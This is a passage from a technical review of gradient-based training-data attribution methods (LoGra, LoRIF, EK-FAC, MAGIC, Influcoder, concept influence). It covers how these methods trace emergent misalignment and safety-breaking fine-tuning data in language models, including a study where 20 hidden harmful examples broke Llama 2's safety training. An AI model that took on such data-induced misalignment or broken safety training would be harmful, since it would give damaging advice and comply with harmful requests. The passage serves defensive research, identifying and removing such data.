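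$P$ and $S$ are nearly equal because both cover one gradient for every training example, and $L$ is usually tiny. The threshold is therefore only a little above 1, so the index saves work from about the second round. The number of queries in a round matters less, since one pass can score hundreds of compressed queries together. Scoring on the fly makes sense when there are few queries and the investigator knows them all in advance.

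*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) built a LoGra index of the 2.2 million examples used to fine-tune OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model with public data. Building the index took 68 hours on one H200 graphics processor, and answering 1,000 queries from it took 13 minutes. Ten such rounds of queries would take about 70 hours with the index, and about four weeks if the features were recomputed for each round.

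With LoGra, a pass over 6,000 short answers takes about six minutes. Ten passes take an hour, so accuracy matters more than time here. Scoring on the fly can therefore use uncompressed gradients. At the speed Choe and colleagues measured for EK-FAC, scoring four queries this way takes about 33 minutes, once the program has estimated the curvature.

The main question about a misaligned model may need only one query, since Paulo and colleagues combined 440 scored replies into a single weighted gradient. An index helps little with one such query and a small dataset. It becomes more useful when the first ranking leads to more questions, such as why the model gives bad financial advice but not bad medical advice. In their guide to Bergson, Quirke and colleagues likewise recommend a store for queries that arrive one after another, and a single pass for small sets of queries or for methods such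 as EK-FAC that don't compress gradients.

### Searching the index

Bergson has a separate command for each approach. According to its *Gradient Collection* page, "build" writes each batch of training gradients to disk, while "score" compares each batch with query gradients the user has already prepared, then discards the batch. A third command, "query", searches a saved index. In either approach, the user can score the queries separately or first average or sum their gradients.

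The search can be exact or approximate. An exact search compares the query with every row. With 57,344 values per row, this takes about 340 million multiplications for 6,000 examples and 57 billion for a million. A graphics processor does either in well under a second once the rows are in its memory, so loading them takes most of the time.

For larger indexes, Bergson can use FAISS, a library for similarity search. FAISS sorts the rows into clusters in advance, compares the query with the centre of each cluster, and searches only the nearest ones. Bergson searches ten clusters by default. It can also leave the rows on disk during the search, or split the index into several parts so that building it takes less memory. (The sample code in the documentation asks for a single cluster, which makes the search exhaustive again.)

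Approximate search works well for near-duplicates, which are usually in the same cluster as the query or a nearby one. It works less well for emergent misalignment, where the responsible examples may have a cosine of only 0.02 with the query. The query is then almost perpendicular to all the cluster centres, and the nearest clusters may not contain most of the linked examples. Approximate search also returns only one end of the ranking, whereas the linear datamodeling score needs a score for every example. Exact search is therefore safer if the index fits on a fast drive.

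### What an index fixes

Every row is a gradient multiplied by random matrices, and it depends on the choice of loss, weights, modules and matrices. In Bergson, the user chooses these settings for an index, along with the length and type of the projection. A query gradient can be compared with the rows only if it uses the same checkpoint, modules and projection. The query's loss can differ, so the query can be any behaviour with a gradient, including a reply that a judge model has scored.

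| Change | What it requires |
|---|---|
| New questions, replies or weights on the replies | A new query |
| Ignoring some of the stored modules | A new search over the remaining columns |
| A different inverse Hessian or damping | A calculation on the stored features |
| More training examples, same model | Gradients for the new examples |
| Gradients of the answer only, instead of the whole text | A rebuild |
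| Modules that the index left out | Another pass, for those modules |
| More projected values per module | Another pass, whose values can be added to the old ones |
| A different checkpoint or adapter | A rebuild |

Some of these have exceptions. Switching from the sum to the average of the token losses only requires dividing each row by its token count afterwards. TrackStar projects several matrices together, so individual matrices can't be removed from its index later. A rescaled adapter counts as a different adapter.

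Bergson can also apply the inverse Hessian or scale each row to length 1 before saving. This shortens later searches but makes another choice permanent, because a row scaled to length 1 loses the gradient's original length. Saving the features without the inverse Hessian adds little work, since Bergson can apply it to the query instead and get the same dot product. The division by the optimiser's squared gradients has to happen before the projection, so changing it means rebuilding the stored features.

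The checkpoint is the most restrictive of these choices. LESS scores four checkpoints and TRAK averages several models, so each needs several sets of features. Retraining after a removal test produces a new model, but the old index still holds features from the old one. The better scores carry over between models and random seeds, the less often an investigator has to rebuild the index.

Saving the gradients while the model trains takes less compute than building an index afterwards. Bergson does this with about 17% extra training time, and Liu and colleagues can attach their library to an existing training program without editing the program. But each saved gradient reflects the weights as they were when its example came up, so a query gradient from the final model isn't strictly comparable with the saved ones. Liu and colleagues note that a cache can serve several attribution methods only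 if it contains the gradients and checkpoints that each method needs.

### LoRIF: less to read and less to invert

With millions of examples, the time needed to read the index limits how long the features can be. Li and colleagues timed LoGra on GPT-2 small, with 232,585 training sequences and 1,000 queries. Loading the stored features took 96% of the total 211 seconds.

The size of the inverse Hessian also limits $D$, the number of projected values per module, to about 100,000 in practice. For example, if the projection shrinks each side of a 768 by 3,072 matrix in GPT-2 small to a quarter of its length, $D$ is 147,456 and the Hessian for that one module takes 87 GB in single precision.

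LoRIF shortens the reading time by treating each module's projected gradient as a small matrix with $k_o$ rows and $k_i$ columns, and approximating it by one column times one row, $uv^\top$. A 64 by 64 feature then takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096. The dot product of two such features is

$$\langle u_q v_q^\top,\; u_i v_i^\top\rangle = (u_q\cdot u_i)(v_q\cdot v_i),$$

so the program never has to multiply the matrices out to compute it. The approximation is possible because the tokens of one text tend to call for similar changes to a layer. It is rough, though. For OLMo-3-7B, a single column and row kept only 31% to 39% of the squared length of the projected gradients, depending on the type of module. For Apertus-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, the figure was 55% to 74%. Li and colleagues can also keep several columns and rows, at a proportionally higher storage cost.

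To avoid the large Hessian, LoRIF keeps only the $r$ directions $e_j$ with the highest curvature $\sigma_j$. The inverse Hessian divides the component along each direction by $\sigma_j+\lambda$, and

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_j+\lambda} = \frac1\lambda\Big(1-\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_j+\lambda}\Big).$$

The influence score is therefore a plain dot product minus a correction for the directions that the program has kept:

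$$q^\top(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g \;\approx\; \frac1\lambda\Big[\,q\cdot g-\sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_j+\lambda}\,(e_j\cdot q)(e_j\cdot g)\Big].$$

If $\lambda=1$ and two directions have curvatures 9 and 0.1, keeping only the direction of curvature 9 still gives it the exact weight, $1/10$. The dropped direction gets a weight of 1 instead of the exact $1/1.1 \approx 0.91$. The error is small for dropped directions whose curvature is well below $\lambda$. For the GPT-2 module above, keeping 4,096 directions takes 2.4 GB instead of 87 GB.

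LoGra's PCA rows remove the low-curvature directions from the features altogether, whereas LoRIF keeps them in the dot product and gives them slightly too much weight. Overweighting them is probably safer than removing them when a misaligned reply looks unlike the training data.

On the GPT-2 test, the one-column features cut the time from 211 seconds to 11, and the shorter Hessian calculation cut it to 7. The table compares complete indexes of the two methods. Li and colleagues measured the LDS on GPT-2 small but could not retrain the larger models often enough to measure it there. For those they used the tail-patch score, which is the rise in the probability of a query's answer after the model trains for one extra step on the training examples ranked highest for that query.

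| Model and method | Quality | Index | Time per batch of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, LoGra | LDS 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 s |
| GPT-2 small, LoRIF | LDS 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 s |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoGra | tail-patch 0.55% | 1,639 GiB | 782 s |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF, same projection | tail-patch 0.50% | 81 GiB | 36 s |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF, longer projection | tail-patch 0.99% | 647 GiB | 470 s |
| Apertus-70B, LoGra | tail-patch 0.18% | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s |
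| Apertus-70B, LoRIF, longer projection | tail-patch 0.39% | 1,335 GiB | 844 s |

The gain comes from how LoRIF uses its disk space. On GPT-2 small, reducing the features to one column and one row at a fixed projection lowered the LDS from 0.353 to 0.207 and shrank the index from 2,298 GiB to 17 GiB. LoGra needed more than eight times the space of that smaller index to reach an LDS of 0.214. Li and colleagues therefore advise lengthening the projection first and adding columns only when it cannot be lengthened further. FactGraSS, which makes features faster to compute but stores them uncompressed, reached an LDS of only 0.097 with a 17 GiB index.

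The tail-patch score tests only the few highest-ranked examples and a single training step, so it is weaker evidence than the LDS, though the two measures mostly agreed across the gradient methods on GPT-2 small. Recomputation is still more accurate. EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.394, against 0.343 for LoRIF's best index, but it took 20 hours to answer 487 queries.

With the longer projection on OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF takes 72 hours to build and LoGra takes 68. LoRIF makes up the difference after about 46 batches of 1,000 queries. With the longer projection on Apertus-70B, that takes 295 batches, which few investigations would need.

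Both bottlenecks nearly disappear for a dataset of 6,000 examples. LoGra's 11 GB index takes about two seconds to read, and the Hessian has curvature in at most 6,000 directions, so a program can keep them all and lose nothing. The reason to use LoRIF on a small dataset would be to make a longer projection practical. Li and colleagues tested this on 1,024 training sequences. They deleted 50 random examples one at a time and retrained GPT-2 small after each deletion, repeating everything with 50 random seeds. LoRIF's scores, with 32 columns per module, had an average rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects, against 0.36 for LoGra. Both correlations are modest, given that averaging over the seeds removes most of the randomness in training.

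### Influcoder: a text encoder in place of gradients

Kachler and colleagues' method, Influcoder, computes gradients for only a sample of the data. In the main experiment, they computed the adapter gradients of Qwen3-4B on 3,000 training examples and 1,500 queries, projected each gradient to 65,536 values, and took the cosine between each example and each query, 4.5 million in total.

They then trained an encoder, a small model that turns a text into a short vector, to reproduce these cosines. The smallest encoder has 68 million parameters and produces 512 numbers per text. Half of the training loss rewards a high correlation between the encoder's cosines and the gradient cosines across a batch. The other half compares the two sets of scores for each query after a softmax, which puts most of the weight on the highest-scoring examples.

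After training, the encoder processes each example once, and an index of 6,000 examples takes about 6 MB. Scoring ran 35 times as fast as LoGra on Qwen3-4B, and 18 times as fast as LoGra on a smaller Qwen model used as a substitute.

However, the encoder takes too much work to set up for small datasets. Its training labels require 4,500 gradients, and computing those takes three quarters of the work of computing 6,000 gradients. Kachler and colleagues found that, on the smaller Qwen model, the encoder overtook LESS only after 7,100 examples and LoGra only after 25,000.

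The encoder also adds error. Projecting the gradients adds little. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, single-query rankings from 65,536 projected values had a correlation of 0.97 with those from the full gradients. More of the error comes from the encoder's imitation of the gradients. An encoder trained on instruction-following examples had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the gradient scores on examples of the same kind, but only 0.06 on ordinary web pages, which it had not seen in training.

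These errors compound. Suppose the gradient cosine has a correlation of 0.3 with the true effect of an example, and the encoder has a correlation of 0.6 with the cosine. If the encoder's mistakes are unrelated to the true effects, the encoder's correlation with the true effects is $0.6\times0.3 = 0.18$.

Emergent misalignment is also hard to trace with any method that reads only the text. In Kachler and colleagues' search for hidden toxic examples, the trained encoder scored 0.65 and 0.71, slightly above GradSim. But the same encoder had already scored 0.54 and 0.55 before it learned anything from gradients, because toxic text is fairly easy to recognise. Subtly wrong advice about a dashboard is harder to recognise, so the encoder would have to learn from a few thousand cosines which features of the wording go with a harmful gradient, and relearn this for each new model and kind of data.

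## How accurate compressed features are in retraining tests

In retraining tests on small language models, compression loses some accuracy, but the influence-function approximation itself loses far more.

### Four methods and 400 retrained models

Quirke and colleagues ran the broadest comparison when they tested Bergson. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and chose 50 test passages as queries. They scored the training data with four methods and compared each method's predictions with the results of 400 retrained models. The table gives the LDS, with 95% confidence intervals, and the Pearson correlation, which compares values instead of ranks.

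| Method | What it uses | LDS | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the training run | 0.983 ± 0.005 | 0.979 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of the training run | 0.387 ± 0.039 | 0.431 |
| EK-FAC | The final model, uncompressed gradients | 0.257 ± 0.015 | 0.295 |
| TrackStar | The final model, 1,024 values per weight matrix | 0.184 ± 0.015 | 0.206 |

MAGIC gives each training example a weight and differentiates the query's loss with respect to these weights. SOURCE divides the training run into segments and treats the gradients and the approximate Hessian as constant within each one. EK-FAC and TrackStar use only the final model.

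MAGIC scores high enough that randomness in retraining can explain little of the other methods' shortfall. Bergson's training program can drop an example by setting its loss weight to zero, which leaves the data order and the make-up of each batch unchanged. If a developer retrains with a new random seed, the order and batches can change, and MAGIC's predictions may be less accurate.

The gap of 0.73 between MAGIC and EK-FAC comes from EK-FAC's use of a single checkpoint and an approximate Hessian, not from compression, since EK-FAC uses full gradients. SOURCE recovers 0.13 of the gap by following the training run in segments. The gap between EK-FAC and TrackStar is only 0.07.

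### How much of the loss is due to compression

Even that 0.07 doesn't isolate the effect of compression, because TrackStar differs from EK-FAC in other ways. EK-FAC estimates the curvature from text that the model predicts, whereas TrackStar uses the actual training text. TrackStar also suppresses whatever the queries have in common and scales every gradient to length 1.

The scaling probably hurts TrackStar in this test because it discards the length of each gradient. This loses part of the size of each effect, which the LDS depends on. Scaling helped in Chang and colleagues' search for facts, but a search only has to rank the right passages at the top.

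In 2024, Choe and colleagues compared LoGra with EK-FAC using the LDS and removal tests. Their three benchmarks were small enough for up to 1,800 retrainings: a simple network for pictures of clothing, a larger image classifier, and GPT-2 on WikiText. LoGra performed slightly worse than EK-FAC and clearly better than plain gradient dot products, a comparison of the models' internal representations, and TRAK. They ran TRAK only on the two image benchmarks because it had no public implementation for language modelling.

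LoGra scored lower than EK-FAC even though it doesn't need the K-FAC assumptions, so the projection presumably lost more accuracy than avoiding those assumptions gained.

We can measure the accuracy lost to compression more cleanly by holding the method fixed and changing only the number of values it keeps. Hu and colleagues did this in *GraSS*, using GPT-2 fine-tuned on 4,656 WikiText sequences, close to the size of a bad-advice dataset. They retrained on 50 random halves of the data. The columns give the LDS for different numbers of values per layer.

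| Compression | 256 values | 1,024 values | 4,096 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 0.119 | 0.182 | 0.234 |
| FactGraSS | 0.113 | 0.178 | 0.236 |
| Random mask only | 0.103 | 0.148 | 0.239 |

Keeping 16 times as many values at least roughly doubles the score. The scores are still rising at 4,096 values, and the table has no results for uncompressed features, so it's unclear where they would level off. Small differences within a column mean little, because 50 retrained models give a noisy estimate.

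These scores are also somewhat higher than an investigator is likely to get in practice, because Hu and colleagues used retrained models to choose the damping $\lambda$. For each compression method and size, they tried ten values from $10^{-7}$ to 100, kept the one with the highest LDS on a tenth of the test queries, and reported the LDS on the rest. An investigator with a 7-billion-parameter model can't retrain it 50 times to choose $\lambda$, and a poor guess could reduce accuracy more than the compression does.

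Their tests of TRAK on smaller models suggest that the effect of feature size varies a lot. Going from 2,048 to 8,192 values raised the LDS by 5% for a digit classifier with 0.11 million parameters, by 14% for an image classifier with 4.8 million, and by 38% for a music model with 13.3 million. The noise in a projected dot product doesn't depend on the length of the original gradient, so length alone can't explain why the larger models gained more. A likelier reason is that their gradients spread over more directions of high curvature, which the projected inverse Hessian has to keep separate. But the tasks also differ, so three models aren't enough to confirm this.

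In the LoRIF tests on GPT-2, Li and colleagues shortened each side of a weight matrix by a factor of 64, 32, 16 or 8, which for a 768 by 3,072 matrix leaves between 576 and 36,864 values. Larger projections gave a substantially higher LDS, but the best stored index still scored about 13% below EK-FAC with full gradients. The Hessian could be compressed with little loss, since keeping far fewer directions of curvature than there are projected values gave an LDS close to that with the full Hessian.

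EK-FAC scored 0.394 in this test and 0.257 in Bergson's, although both used GPT-2. An LDS therefore depends heavily on the data and the training run, so it is safe to compare methods only within one experiment. Within each of these experiments, compressing to a few thousand values or more per matrix lowers the LDS, but by much less than the gap between EK-FAC and MAGIC.

### The case that influence functions fail on language models

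Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions don't work in most settings. They fine-tuned LoRA adapters for two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, and tested whether each method ranked the expected training examples first. Three of the methods used gradients: a plain dot product, DataInf, and LiSSA, which iteratively estimates the inverse Hessian's effect on a gradient. The fourth, representation similarity, compares the model's internal activations on two texts and needs no gradients.

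In one experiment, they hid 20 harmful examples among harmless ones. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data alone left the success rate of harmful requests at 0.48%, and adding the 20 examples raised it to 90.48%, so those examples were clearly responsible. When half of the dataset was harmful, the gradient methods nearly always ranked a harmful example first. When only 20 of 250 examples were harmful, they mostly failed:

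| Method | Llama 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| LiSSA | 0.3% | 21.2% |
| DataInf | 7.3% | 10.0% |
| Representation similarity | 97.7% | 96.0% |

For one harmful reply, about insider trading, DataInf's top result was a text about recycling paper.

This is a stronger objection than a failed keyword search, because the harmless-only model tests the effect of removing the whole group. But part of the failure may come from the choice of score. On Llama 2, the dot product was right 0.1% of the time, while picking examples at random would be right 8% of the time. A result that far below chance suggests that some harmless examples rank at the top for nearly every query, as examples with very long gradients would. None of the three gradient methods divided by the gradients' lengths. In a similar test by Kachler and colleagues, the cosine between gradients found hidden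 toxic examples far better than DataInf did.

Li, Zhao and colleagues give three reasons for the poor results. The first is error in the inverse Hessian. They argue that a fine-tuned adapter has curvature in only a few directions, so that with damping $\lambda$ the inverse is nearly a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$(H+\lambda I)^{-1} \approx \frac1\lambda I, \qquad \text{with an error of about } \frac{\lVert H\rVert}{\lambda^2}.$$

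If so, the correction does almost nothing. However few directions have any curvature, the error is small compared with $1/\lambda$ only if the largest curvature is well below $\lambda$. For example, if $\lambda = 1$ and one direction in a million has a curvature of 9, the inverse looks like the identity almost everywhere, but it gives that direction a weight of 0.1 instead of 1. Under the Fisher approximation, every training gradient lies within the directions that have curvature, so those few directions are the ones that matter. LiSSA and the dot product gave nearly identical results in these experiments, which suggests that the correction was too weak there. This criticism is about how a program approximates and damps the Hessian, and a better approximation could fix the problem.

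The second reason is that influence functions assume training has reached a minimum, and fine-tuning may not reach one. The accuracy of DataInf and of the dot product rose and fell during training, while that of representation similarity stayed high. This problem affects influence functions with or without compression, and it fits the large gap that Quirke and colleagues found between MAGIC and the methods that use only the final model.

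The third reason is that changes in parameters may not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data broke the model's safety training. The models trained on mixed and harmful data behaved almost identically, yet they were as far apart as the models trained on mixed and harmless data. Total distance is therefore a poor guide to behaviour. But an influence score measures how far a change goes along the query gradient, which can be a small part of the total movement, and Li, Zhao and colleagues did not measure that part. Their result would be a serious objection to ranking examples by how much they move the model, but it is a weak one to ranking them by their effect on a particular reply.

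All three gradient methods used the adapter's full gradients, so none of these results is evidence against random projection. They also don't show that representation similarity works better for emergent misalignment, because the harmful training examples in these tests resembled the harmful queries. In emergent misalignment, the training example might be wrong advice about a dashboard and the query a reply about robbing a bank, which have little in common.

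### A test with controlled training data

A weakness of such tests is that the experimenter decides which examples ought to be influential. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence by retraining. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each property they wanted to trace, they trained a second model on the same data without the sentences that showed it. The properties were four points of grammar, such as matching "himself" to "the boy", and facts that link two names, such as a capital and its country. They kept only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

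They then ranked up to about 5 million training sentences for each query and counted how many of the top ten showed the property. For the models with the most training data, the best gradient method scored as follows:

| Property | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" | 86% |
| Word order in questions; words such as "anymore" | up to 51% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 30% |
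| Facts, mixed public-domain text | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

A keyword search was perfect on reflexives, matched the best gradient method on questions and was worse on the rest. When scores were averaged over queries, however, sentences with the property nearly always scored higher than other sentences, even where the top ten sentences for single queries were poor.

Some of the apparent mistakes look reasonable. For reflexives, a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" lacks the target word but still teaches agreement between a pronoun and its subject. Facts are harder to judge. Two thirds of the top results on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the fact's two names. But removing the sentences that linked the names lowered the model's accuracy by only three or four points, so the model may have learned many facts from indirect evidence.

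On Wikipedia, 22% of the top results for facts were fragments without a verb, such as a city name followed by a date. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this failure to scaling every gradient to length 1 when scoring, which makes a single mention count for more in a very short text. Keeping the gradient lengths and dividing them out both have drawbacks.

The main results all use compressed gradients, so they can't separate compression error from other errors on their own. Sindlinger and colleagues came closer to isolating compression error in a smaller comparison, with 16 pairs of queries for each grammatical property and 500,000 sentences. They computed K-FAC scores with full training gradients, and again with the gradients projected after the Hessian correction. They also tried a faster version that combines the correction with the projection.

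The two projected versions ranked sentences similarly, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97. The full-gradient version's rankings correlated with theirs at only 0.20 to 0.75. It was never the best version for any property, but its share of correct sentences in the top ten was at most six points below the best. Projection seems to change much of the ranking without making the top ten less accurate. The full-gradient version isn't an exact reference, though, because it approximates the query gradients to save memory.

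The choice of Hessian mattered more. K-FAC was the most reliable method overall, TrackStar was slightly better on facts, and cosine similarity without a Hessian was consistently the weakest. These results come from small models, each trained with a single random seed.

### Whether a low LDS rules out ranking groups

An LDS of 0.2 is probably too low for explaining a reply by its single most influential training example, but removing a few hundred examples at once can work with a less accurate ranking.

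Suppose a retrained model's behaviour is a constant plus the sum of the effects $t_i$ of its training examples. For random subsets of a fixed size, the Pearson correlation between this behaviour and the summed scores $\tau_i$ then equals the correlation between $\tau_i$ and $t_i$ across individual examples. TrackStar's 0.206 would therefore mean that its scores correlate at about 0.2 with the true effects.

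Now delete the tenth of the examples with the highest scores. If scores and effects are roughly normally distributed, the deleted examples have an average effect of

$$1.755 \times \text{corr}(\tau, t)$$

standard deviations above the mean. That comes to 0.36 for TrackStar, 0.52 for EK-FAC and 1.72 for MAGIC. A random choice of 600 examples out of 6,000 would average zero, give or take 0.04. Deleting TrackStar's top 600 would therefore beat random deletion by a wide margin, even though it would achieve only about a fifth of what a perfect ranking could.

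Real effects may not follow this pattern. If a few examples cause most of the damage, a weak ranking can miss them. The effects of individual examples also don't simply add up. If thousands of examples in a dataset teach the same bad behaviour, deleting a tenth of the dataset may change very little, however good the ranking.

Averaging the gradients of many queries can help, because errors that differ between queries partly cancel. Averaging also removes the parts of the gradients specific to each reply, which leaves a shorter vector and so less noise from random projection. But it doesn't remove errors that all queries share, such as those from using only the final model. A single-query LDS gives little information about the size of these shared errors, so a removal test on the misaligned model is the only direct check.

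Quirke and colleagues recommend a method like MAGIC when the precise order of the examples matters or when safety filtering needs very high accuracy. It may be practical for a bad-advice dataset, because they ran MAGIC on 130 million training tokens in their biosecurity study, about 70 times as many as 6,000 answers of 300 tokens would contain. MAGIC requires control of the training run, and each new query needs another pass back through the run, so it suits a single combined query better than many separate ones.

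## Finding the examples that drive emergent misalignment

Two 2026 studies ran the removal test on models with emergent misalignment, one using compressed adapter gradients and the other using a mix of gradients and internal activations. Both found that some bad examples do far more damage than others, but deleting the worst ones helped less than one might hope.

### Deleting a fifth of the career advice

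Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI used three of Wang and colleagues' wrong-advice datasets, on cars, careers and education, and trained on 5,900 examples from each. Their main model was OLMo 3 7B-SFT, with rank-32 adapters added to every linear module. They trained for one epoch, or about 370 steps of 16 examples. They counted a reply as misaligned if the judge model scored it below 3 out of 9. Before fine-tuning, the judge rated more than 95% of the model's replies as aligned.

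Paulo and colleagues used the weighted gradient of 440 scored replies as the query and compared it with the training examples in two ways. The first score, which takes less compute, is a cosine similarity. It uses only the gradients of the adapter's parameters at the final checkpoint, with each module's gradient randomly projected to 256 dimensions. The second, EK-FAC, adds an approximate inverse Hessian. For comparison, they also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that labels questions and replies as harmful or harmless without using the model's internals.

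They then deleted a fifth of the career advice, retrained 12 times and measured misalignment again:

| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random examples | about 45% |
| Highest influence | about 40% |
| Lowest influence | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

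Each influence ranking led to models almost 15 points apart, compared with about 2 points for WildGuard. The gap was also wider for influence scores than for WildGuard on the car and education datasets. EK-FAC did slightly better than the cosine, but Paulo and colleagues used the cosine for all their later work on other models because it is much faster.

Several simpler explanations do not account for the results. Deleting data shortens training, but repeating some of the remaining examples to restore the number of steps gave nearly the same results. The length of an example and the model's loss on it predicted very little. The query came from the same 44 questions as the final measurement, but a query built from half of them worked just as well on the full set. A query built only from questions about the model's worldview, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, still ranked examples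 usefully for questions about kitchen fires and overdoses.

### Why the drop is only five points

Every example in the career dataset is bad advice, so after a fifth of them are removed, the rest still teach the model to give bad advice. Training on a random 5% of the data (295 examples) produced slightly more misalignment than training on the whole dataset. With only 1% (59 examples), the model stayed mostly aligned.

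The choice of examples matters more when there are few of them. The misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on which 5% of the data Paulo and colleagues trained on. They also trained on 1% of the data, repeating it until the number of updates matched a full run. The most influential 1% produced most of the usual misalignment, while the least influential 1% barely raised it.

A removal test doesn't show whether the middle of a ranking is meaningful, so they also sorted the data by score, split it into ten equal parts and trained on each part alone. The top tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 points above that of a random tenth, and the bottom tenth about 20 points below. Between them, the rate fell across the whole range, though not at every step. This is better than the low LDS values for GPT-2 might suggest, probably because each part contains 590 examples, so the errors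 in individual scores average out.

The scores partly measure how well an example teaches the narrow task of giving bad advice. A model trained on the least influential fifth of the data gave bad career advice slightly under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for a model trained on the full dataset. Some of its lower broad misalignment may therefore come from learning the narrow task less thoroughly.

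### Good advice mixed with bad

The career dataset is an unfair test of WildGuard, which Han and colleagues built in 2024 to separate harmful text from harmless text. WildGuard labelled all the bad advice as unsafe, so Paulo and colleagues had to rank the examples by its log-probabilities, which nobody had calibrated for comparing one piece of bad advice with another. They therefore repeated the test on a dataset that was half good advice and half bad.

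WildGuard ranked a random bad example as more harmful than a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.71% for EK-FAC. Yet deleting the 20% of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest left the model slightly less misaligned than deleting WildGuard's top 20%.

Out of 100 examples, 50 are bad. WildGuard's top 20 are all bad, so removing them leaves 30 bad examples out of 80, or 37.5%. About 96% of EK-FAC's top 20 are bad, so removing them leaves about 30.8 out of 80, or 38.5%. The EK-FAC model did slightly better despite seeing a larger share of bad advice, which makes sense if EK-FAC removed the more damaging advice.

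The advantage is small, and a developer who can delete half of the data should use WildGuard here. Quirke and colleagues describe an earlier workshop study from 2025, in which Jaburi and colleagues also found that filtering by gradient scores reduced emergent misalignment about as much as filtering with WildGuard, and sometimes more. Gradients ought to be most useful where a classifier doesn't flag the bad examples, as when Llama Guard missed the wrong maths answers, but these advice datasets don't test that.

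### What the influential examples look like

The top-ranked career advice is often absurd. In one example, a customer service worker returning after a three-year break is told to claim to have been undercover for an intelligence agency. Near the bottom of the ranking, an analyst with nine years' experience who wants rigorous training in risk analysis is recommended a beginner's Excel class.

But the difference is hard to see in other cases. One of the most influential examples is advice to a digital strategist to avoid formal education and post on social media instead. One of the least influential is advice to an aspiring farmer to skip formal education and start planting in the backyard. A reader would probably classify them the same way.

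Paulo and colleagues asked a language model to grade the examples on five properties, including wrongness, subtlety and potential for harm. Influence correlated moderately with wrongness and with overconfidence. Selecting data by these grades changed misalignment less than selecting by influence did, so the grades leave out some of what makes examples drive misalignment. The link with obvious wrongness also fits poorly with Wang and colleagues' finding that subtly wrong datasets misaligned GPT-4o slightly more than obviously wrong ones, although they compared whole datasets and used a different model.

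Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, also argue that harmful examples don't affect behaviour on all other prompts equally. They found that misalignment appeared more readily when training and test prompts had a similar structure, and when the prompts left more room for a coherent harmful answer. Paulo and colleagues consider this experimental setup more artificial than their own.

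### Scores from another seed or another model

If the same examples were damaging for every model, a developer could compute the scores once on a small model and reuse them. Paulo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85 between scores from training runs of the same model with different seeds. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 on car advice, and it was negative for some pairs on career and education advice.

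Noise between seeds explains only part of the disagreement. If each model's scores correlate at 0.8 with those from its own reruns, then an observed correlation of 0.45 between two models corresponds to about $0.45/0.8 = 0.56$ after correcting for that noise. The examples that matter appear to differ between models, or at least their scores do.

They also tested the transfer by retraining OLMo on data filtered with scores from Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The effects were mostly in the expected direction, but the gap between deleting the top and bottom fifth was smaller than with OLMo's own scores. The same held when Qwen 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B was the target. Scores from the same model family didn't transfer clearly better than scores from another family, and transfer from a large model to a small one could differ a lot from transfer the other way.

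Each model's own scores were much more reliable. In ten further Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, deleting the most influential fifth of the examples always gave a lower misalignment rate than deleting the least influential fifth. For most models, this gap was wider than the one obtained with WildGuard.

This limits how much compute one can save. A gradient index built on a small stand-in model loses part of the effect, and a ranking from a stand-in adapter trained on the same data as a fully fine-tuned model might too. Averaging the scores from a few seeds can make the ranking more stable.

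### Replacing gradients with activations

Besides gradients, we can use a model's activations to trace its behaviour. Each layer produces a vector of activations for every token the model reads. Researchers have found directions in these vectors, called persona vectors, that track traits such as "evil" or sycophancy. If such a direction exists for the misaligned behaviour, we can measure how strongly each training example's activations point along it.

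*Concept Influence*, by Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, connects this idea to influence functions. Their method keeps the usual formula but changes the query. Let $v$ be the direction for a trait and $a(x)$ the activations for a text $x$ at one layer. The score of a training example $z$ is then, up to a sign,

$$\big(\nabla_\theta\, [\,v\cdot a(x_{\text{test}})\,]\big)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(z).$$

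The query gradient now measures how changes in the parameters would strengthen the trait, instead of how they would raise the probability of particular words. This helps when a bad reply contains irrelevant detail. For example, one reply about armed revenge also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions pointed to clusters of training data about legal terms and tax relief. With the trait as the query, the top clusters were about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

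The formula still needs parameter gradients, but Kowal and colleagues derive much cheaper versions by dropping parts of it:

1. They replace the inverse Hessian with the identity. Both gradients pass through the activations, so the chain rule turns the score into $v^\top M\, \nabla_a \ell(z)$, where $M$ describes how parameter changes caused by the training text alter the activations on the test text.
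2. They replace $M$ with the identity as well. The score becomes $v\cdot\nabla_a\ell(z)$, and parameter gradients are no longer necessary.
3. The gradient of the loss with respect to the activations says how they would have to move to make the training answer likelier. So they swap it for the difference between the activations on the training answer and on the model's own answer to the same question. This score is called projection difference.
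4. They drop the model's own answer and keep only $v\cdot a(z)$, which they call a vector filter.

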